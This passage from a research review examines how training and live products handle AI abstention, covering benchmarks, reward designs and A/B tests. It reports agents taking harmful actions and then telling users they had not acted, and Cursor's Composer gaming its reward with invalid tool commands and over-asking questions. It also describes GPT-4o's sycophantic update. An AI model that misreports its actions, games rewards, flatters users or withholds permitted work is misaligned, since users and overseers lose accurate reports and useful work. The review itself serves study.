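| Search agent, fixed reward of 0.2 | 6.4 | 16.3 | 0.39 |
| Search agent, AWA-RL after search examples | 2.3 | 15.7 | 0.15 |

Even the search agent that refused more than half of the questions would be the better choice if a wrong answer did half as much harm as a right answer does good. So a large fall in accuracy is not enough reason to reject a method. But the models in all of these studies were small and often wrong, which makes errors easy to avoid.

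### Seeking help instead of stopping

A model that can't answer a question from memory may be able to look up the answer. *MASH*, a 2026 ICML paper, trains a model by rewarding right answers and reducing that reward with each search, so the model gets the highest reward by searching only when it would probably answer wrongly otherwise. A developer can then treat an attempt to search as an admission of ignorance, and either allow the search or stop the model there.

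On questions that require combining several facts, this method's answers were 7.6% more accurate than those from earlier methods of training models to search sparingly. When searches were counted as abstentions, it performed about as well as methods that require developers to work out in advance which questions a model can answer. For the engineer who wants the heating value of coal coke, a model that looks up the figure is clearly more useful than one that says "I don't know", and no right answers are lost as long as the search works.

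Models don't manage this trade-off well without such training. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) deducted points when models waited for an expert's answer. When the deduction was 0.8 points, asking for help could only lower the score, yet seven models still asked on 20% to 96% of questions. Six of them asked more often at the largest deduction than with no deduction.

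Search doesn't remove the need to abstain either. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), adding search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered abstention accuracy on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Models often kept searching for answers that did not exist, which cost money without making them more likely to stop.

### Agents that should sometimes not act

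A wrong answer from an agent can mean a cancelled flight or a payment to the wrong person. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes acting a mistake. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version where it should stop, the file is labelled 2024 but the official registry lists the approved version as 2025.

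On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks on which they should act and 59.1% of those on which they should abstain. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both halves of a pair correctly 59.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 59.4% of the time. They reached those scores in different ways:

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
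| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |

Across 136 combinations of model and task category, success at acting and success at abstaining had a correlation of −0.25. This was statistically significant but weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation. Some of the correlation may reflect the categories themselves. In the category that tested contradictory instructions, for example, nearly all models did well on the version without a contradiction and badly on the version with one.

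The study compares existing models and does not test training, so it doesn't show whether teaching Gemini 3 Flash to abstain more often would stop it from finishing tasks. The evidence from model families is mixed, since newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at abstaining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at abstaining. The tasks also cover more than ignorance, because an agent should sometimes pause before a very risky action even if it knows how to carry it out.

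A passing score for acting means only that the agent took the required actions or produced the requested report. An agent can pass without doing the whole job well, so the score is closer to a measure of over-abstention than of finished work.

The errors show why the penalty for acting wrongly can be so high. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it acted and then told the user it had not. Yet the models abstained no more reliably when a task would change something than when the user only wanted information.

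### Effects on writing and other abilities

There is little evidence on how abstention training affects unrelated abilities. Of these training studies, only the one by Yang and colleagues scored writing and general conversation, and it used two older language models as judges. None measured how well a model follows detailed instructions or writes working software. Leng and colleagues tested open-ended responses and found small effects, but they had trained models to state confidence, not to abstain.

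Gao and colleagues checked whether training on factual questions affected reasoning. On school maths, Llama 3.1 8B went from 83.7% right before training to 86.1% after KARL. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the results were less reassuring:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 33.6% | 2.1% |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
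| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 53.4% | 18.5% | 28.1% |
| KARL | 62.5% | 26.2% | 11.3% |

With fixed rewards, the model learned to abstain on factual questions and then also abstained on more than a quarter of the reasoning tasks, which it had not seen in training. Its accuracy fell by 10.9 points. The model may not have lost any reasoning ability, but a user would still not get those answers. The effect was much smaller with KARL.

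### How much of the loss is unavoidable

Comparing accuracy before and after training mixes up how well a model answers with how well it chooses what to withhold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates them by comparing methods at the same coverage, the share of questions answered. At equal coverage, one method can make fewer errors than another only by giving better answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold.

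Researchers compared two ways of getting models to abstain, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. One was TruthRL, which trains models with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The other left the models unchanged and withheld answers according to semantic entropy, a measure of how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. Of the questions on which the TruthRL models abstained, the original models had got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% for semantic entropy. Abstention training had therefore made the models no better than semantic entropy at choosing which answers to withhold. The TruthRL models still made fewer errors, because training on right answers had improved the answers they gave.

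This suggested a simpler method, which the researchers call TAPS. They trained each model only to answer correctly, then added a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. After the model writes an answer, TAPS withholds it if the estimate is below a chosen threshold. The table shows the average share of answers that were wrong, with TAPS set to the same coverage as each method it is compared with.

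| Method | Wrong answers | TAPS at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, average of three versions | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a method with changing rewards | 32.0% | 22.6% |

TAPS has only a small advantage over TruthRL and did better in just 17 of 27 comparisons. Its greater benefit is that a developer can control coverage by moving its threshold at any time. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of nine settings. With TAPS, the withheld answer also remains available, so a product could show it with a hedge to users who want it.

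These results roughly show the loss that no training method has yet avoided. If 84.6% of withheld answers are wrong, the other 15.4% are right, so the user loses about 18 right answers for every 100 wrong ones avoided. The loss will be larger for a model that makes fewer errors, because more of the answers it withholds will be right. Better confidence estimates would reduce the loss. The other losses in these experiments come from the training method, such as a reward that teaches a model to abstain on questions it can answer.

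Most of KARL's loss seems unavoidable. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the published figures for TAPS imply 41 right answers and 16 wrong ones per 100 questions, at 57% coverage. KARL gave 43 right and 17 wrong, at 59% coverage. The two studies used different prompts and graders, so the comparison is only approximate, but a carefully designed reward and a simple threshold on an accurate model gave nearly the same results. Both gave about 14 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Gao and colleagues' model did when it answered everything.

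## What companies report from live products

Companies can measure whether people stop using a model that declines to answer, which the training studies could not do. They use A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compare how the groups behave. The clearest published results come from code editors, where a model can withhold a suggestion without the programmer noticing.

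### When a code editor suggests nothing

Cursor is a code editor with an autocomplete model called Tab. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next change, and the programmer can accept it with one key. Sometimes the code so far doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, so no model could make a good prediction. A wrong suggestion in those cases interrupts the programmer's work without helping.

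In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how they trained the model to stay silent in such cases. They illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

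Showing a suggestion therefore earns more reward than showing nothing when p is above 25%. This is the earlier threshold rule for the case where a rejected suggestion does a third as much harm as an accepted one does good. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model can go on to suggest changes elsewhere, so the product's threshold may differ.

The new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about level (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would show 79 in the same situations. Programmers would still accept about 25 but would reject only 54, which is 21 fewer than before.

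Withholding suggestions may not explain all of the improvement, because the same training also rewarded better suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain also don't say how they compared the two models or for how long.

### How much a filter can do alone

An earlier study gives an idea of what withholding suggestions can achieve without a better model. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft who worked with GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. They trained a separate model to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, then worked out which past suggestions that model would have hidden. Copilot had shown all of them, so the researchers knew how the programmer had responded to each one.

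The table gives the results for two settings of the filter, per 100 suggestions. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| | Shown and accepted | Shown and rejected | Hidden, had been accepted | Hidden, had been rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 22.5 | 77.5 | – | – | 22.5% |
| Filter hides 25.3% | 21.2 | 53.5 | 1.3 | 24.0 | 28% |
| Filter hides 52.9% | 17.9 | 29.2 | 4.6 | 48.3 | 38% |

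Mozannar and colleagues put the acceptance rate in the last row at 45.6% and expect this to be an overestimate. Their formula removes 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, but it should remove 4.6 accepted suggestions for every 100 shown.

The milder filter would have raised the acceptance rate by about 26%, close to Cursor's 28%, but lost about 6% of the accepted suggestions. Most of Cursor's gain could therefore have come from showing fewer suggestions, with slightly better suggestions making up for the small loss.

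The filter told the two kinds of suggestion apart with an AUROC of about 0.8, within the range that Yona and her co-authors found for factual questions. It lost so little because programmers rejected more than three-quarters of all suggestions, so there were plenty of bad ones to hide. The model that Yona and her co-authors simulated was usually right, so it had far fewer bad answers to hide.

Mozannar and colleagues also worked out what the threshold should be if the aim is to save programmers time. A suggestion is worth showing when the chance of acceptance is above:

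(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

If checking takes 1.5 seconds, waiting half a second, writing the code 10 seconds and editing an accepted suggestion 2 seconds, the threshold is 2/8, or 25%. But the researchers could not estimate these times well enough to use the formula directly. Their best model explained only 13% of the variation in how long programmers took to check a suggestion, so they relied on the chance of acceptance alone.

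Even a correct suggestion can be unwelcome, depending on what the programmer is doing at the time. In a smaller study with 21 programmers, adding their own accounts of what they had been doing, such as thinking or reading documentation, raised the accuracy of the predictions from 62% to 84%.

The main study only replayed past sessions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that a rejected suggestion may still have given the programmer an idea, and that only a study with users could show whether the filter makes people more productive.

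### Why acceptance alone misleads

A model can raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only what is easy to get right. GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible rate, but explains in *The road to better completions* that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. A newer model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of retained characters by 20%.

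Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias with correct solutions to 164 Python problems. They cut each solution off at every point and had an acceptance model score the pieces. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, the highest-scoring piece was from the first fifth of the solution on more than 60 problems. On at least 40, that piece was a single token, meaning a word or part of one. The first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion, so a model trained only for acceptance could learn to offer very little at a time.

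Training can also make a model write too much. An early version of GitHub's new model wrote long completions padded with comments until its developers added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

*Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) also reports A/B results for a feature that suggests the next edit anywhere in a file. GitHub compared each release with the version then in use. The last column is calculated from the first two, assuming all the changes are relative.

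| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate at which developers hid suggestions | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The May release closely matches Cursor's result. GitHub had made the model offer fewer suggestions because developers complained of too many, and the number they accepted didn't change. In November, the number accepted fell slightly. Some useful suggestions may have been lost, or the remaining ones may each have been more useful. The April release shows that a better model can make more suggestions and still have a higher share of them accepted.

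An earlier GitHub prototype was so cautious that it was nearly useless. GitHub had trained it on pull requests, the finished sets of changes that programmers submit for review. It avoided unfinished code, often suggested nothing and did worse in practice than an ordinary language model. Some developers have asked GitHub for fewer suggestions and others for a more assertive model, so the company is exploring a version that adapts to each person.

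These results don't carry over directly to chat. A programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, while someone who has asked a chatbot a question is waiting for an answer. For every 100 suggestions it had made before, Cursor's model made about 21 fewer and avoided about 21 rejections, so the change was worthwhile if a rejected suggestion is more annoying than silence, which is almost certainly true in an editor. In the experiment by Nahar and her co-authors, people liked abstentions less than wrong answers, so replacing wrong answers with abstentions one for one would have lowered a chatbot's ratings.

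### An agent that asked instead of editing

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands at a user's request. On 26 March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer had learned to withhold too much. Cursor trains Composer on data from live use and can release a new version every five hours. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes.

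Cursor's coding model, Composer, began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a flaw in the reward meant that it was never discouraged from asking too often, and the share of responses that included edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the system and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

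Tab's illustrative reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but a suggestion with a good chance of acceptance earns more. Composer's reward apparently never made editing the better choice. Cursor describes neither the flaw nor the correction in detail. The failure resembles the blanket abstention in the training experiments, except that Composer asked a question instead of saying "I don't know".

Composer had earlier avoided penalties in another way. Cursor used to discard training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor solved this by counting those examples as failures.

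The same post includes A/B results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

These figures measure the overall effect of live training on Composer 1.5, so they don't show how much the extra questions reduced its usefulness or how much the correction helped. Cursor doesn't report how users reacted while the agent was asking too often. The case is good evidence that a live product can drift into over-abstention, and that its developers may miss this if they judge only the work it attempts. An agent that edits only when success is likely would have an excellent record on its edits, so developers also need to track how often it edits.

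### What the GPT-4o withdrawal shows

The best-documented case from a chat product is a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI then tried the model with a small number of users, whose ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use also seemed positive. Some expert testers felt that the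 model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users appeared to like it.

In its first explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

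The episode shows that users in a short live test can approve of a model that its developer withdraws within days. Immediate ratings also failed to distinguish good advice from bad in the shopping experiment. OpenAI's usage data didn't reveal the problem either, so replacing ratings with a few days of usage data may not be enough.

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew is not evidence about abstention. OpenAI doesn't report how often ChatGPT said "I don't know" with or without the update, how accurate it was in either case, or whether anyone stopped using it. The company withdrew the update on its own judgment, so the case can't show whether users would have left if it had kept the update.

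OpenAI had used tests for hallucination mainly to track progress. It has now committed to treating hallucination and unreliability as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B results look good. A company with that rule could release a model that abstains more and scores slightly lower with users.

### The nearest published tests

As of December 2026, no company appears to have published an A/B test that isolates the effect of abstention or hedging in a chatbot, search product, voice assistant or customer-service system, though companies may have run such tests privately. The closest published tests change something related or change too many things at once.

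Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *A Transformer-Based User Satisfaction Prediction for Proactive Interaction Mechanism in DuerOS*, tested clarifying questions in Baidu's voice assistant. Before the assistant responded, a model predicted whether the user would be satisfied. If predicted satisfaction was too low, the assistant asked a question instead. For example, if it misheard a request for the song "Show Me Love" as "Show Up", a question would let the user correct it.

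The researchers divided users into four groups for two weeks. One group always got the assistant's first response, and each of the others had a different prediction model. Human annotators then judged 1,000 requests from each group. When the assistant asked a question, the annotators counted the exchange as satisfactory only if both the question and the next response were. The share of satisfactory requests was 65.4% without questions and 68.4% with the best prediction model. With 1,000 requests per group, a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

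The test suggests that an assistant can sometimes hold back its first response without annoying people, but it involved clarifying questions, not admissions of ignorance. Shen and colleagues also had annotators judge satisfaction and did not measure whether users came back. A later test of the same assistant, *Reward-Driven Interaction* (2025), divided users between two prediction models. It had no group without questions, so it can't show the effect of asking them.

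Customer service is a closer parallel, because an assistant that can't help may offer to connect the customer to a person. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a redesigned assistant at Airbnb on 1,346 users, while 1,328 others kept the old one.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that offered a human agent | 9.56% | 2.49% |
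| Responses that transferred a user who had asked for one | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Rate at which users were handed to a human | 8.56% | 8.20% |

Airbnb's assistant offered human help about a quarter as often as before, but nearly as many users still reached a human agent. Many of the old offers may have been unnecessary, much like over-abstention. The share of users who solved their problem without an agent rose by 5.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 12. Airbnb had also changed the prompts, the training and the division of work between models, so the result can't be attributed to fewer offers.

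One part of the redesign did make the assistant withhold more. When a customer asks for help, the assistant can display a card for the reservation it predicts they mean. In a replay of about 1,000 past requests, the share of displayed cards that were right rose from 8.3% to 89.1%, while the share of needed cards it displayed fell from 75.2% to 67.3%. For every 100 cards customers needed, the new version displayed about 8 fewer right cards and about 820 fewer wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues don't report how this change alone affected live users.

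Some companies could clearly run the missing test. Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin and charges 99 cents for each problem it resolves. In *The Customer Service Revolution*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, says the company checks how often new models hallucinate and how often they answer. He says it then runs A/B tests large enough to detect changes of a tenth of a percentage point in the share of problems resolved. He adds that ideas that do well in offline tests have often done worse with real customers, which is a good reason not to rely on laboratory ratings of abstention.

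### The missing chat experiment

A useful test would keep the underlying model the same for everyone and vary only what users see when it is unsure. The model would write an answer to every question and estimate its chance of being right, as in the threshold method from the training studies. The company would save the answer even if the user never saw it. It would then assign users at random to four groups:

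| Group | What users see when confidence is below the cut-off |
|---|---|
| Plain | The answer, with no expression of doubt |
| Hedged | The answer, with a specific reason for doubt |
| Abstaining | The reason the model can't answer, and where to look |
| Random abstention | The plain answer; the model withholds an equal number of answers chosen at random from all questions |

Comparing the plain and abstaining groups would show the total effect of calibrated abstention. The random group would show how much of that effect depends on which answers are withheld, and the hedged group would show whether people prefer a hedged answer to none. Each person should stay in the same group, because an abstention one week might affect whether they return the next.

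The company would need to record four things:

1. **Abstention rate.** Separate runs at perhaps 2%, 10% and 30% of questions would show where people begin to object. The highest is the rate that Xing suggested when he predicted that users would leave.
2. **Correctness of withheld answers.** Experts would grade a sample of the saved answers, without knowing the group, along with a sample of those that users saw. This would give the number of right answers lost and wrong ones avoided.
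3. **Retention.** The company would record who was still using the chatbot after four and eight weeks, by which time some users would have discovered errors.
4. **What users achieved.** A follow-up a few days later could ask whether they had found a right answer, from the chatbot or elsewhere, and whether they had acted on a wrong one.

Retention should be read alongside the other measures, because people may keep returning to a chatbot that misleads them. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares A/B tests to a step of reinforcement learning, because a company that keeps only the updates that improve retention is selecting for retention, whatever each update was meant to do. The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success for ChatGPT. The investigation also identified nearly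 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT.

Many users might never ask a question on which the model abstains, and including them would dilute the result. If a fifth of users saw an abstention and their retention fell by five percentage points, retention across the whole group would fall by only one point. The company could avoid this by comparing only users who had asked at least one question on which the model's confidence was below the cut-off. It could identify them in the plain, hedged and abstaining groups, since the model would estimate its confidence for everyone.

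A large chatbot has enough users to detect small changes in how many people keep using it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a different change to a live assistant, with about 6,700 users in each group, that detected a 2.6-point rise in the share who returned after seven days. If 40% of users would normally still be active after four weeks, a test would need about 38,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall.
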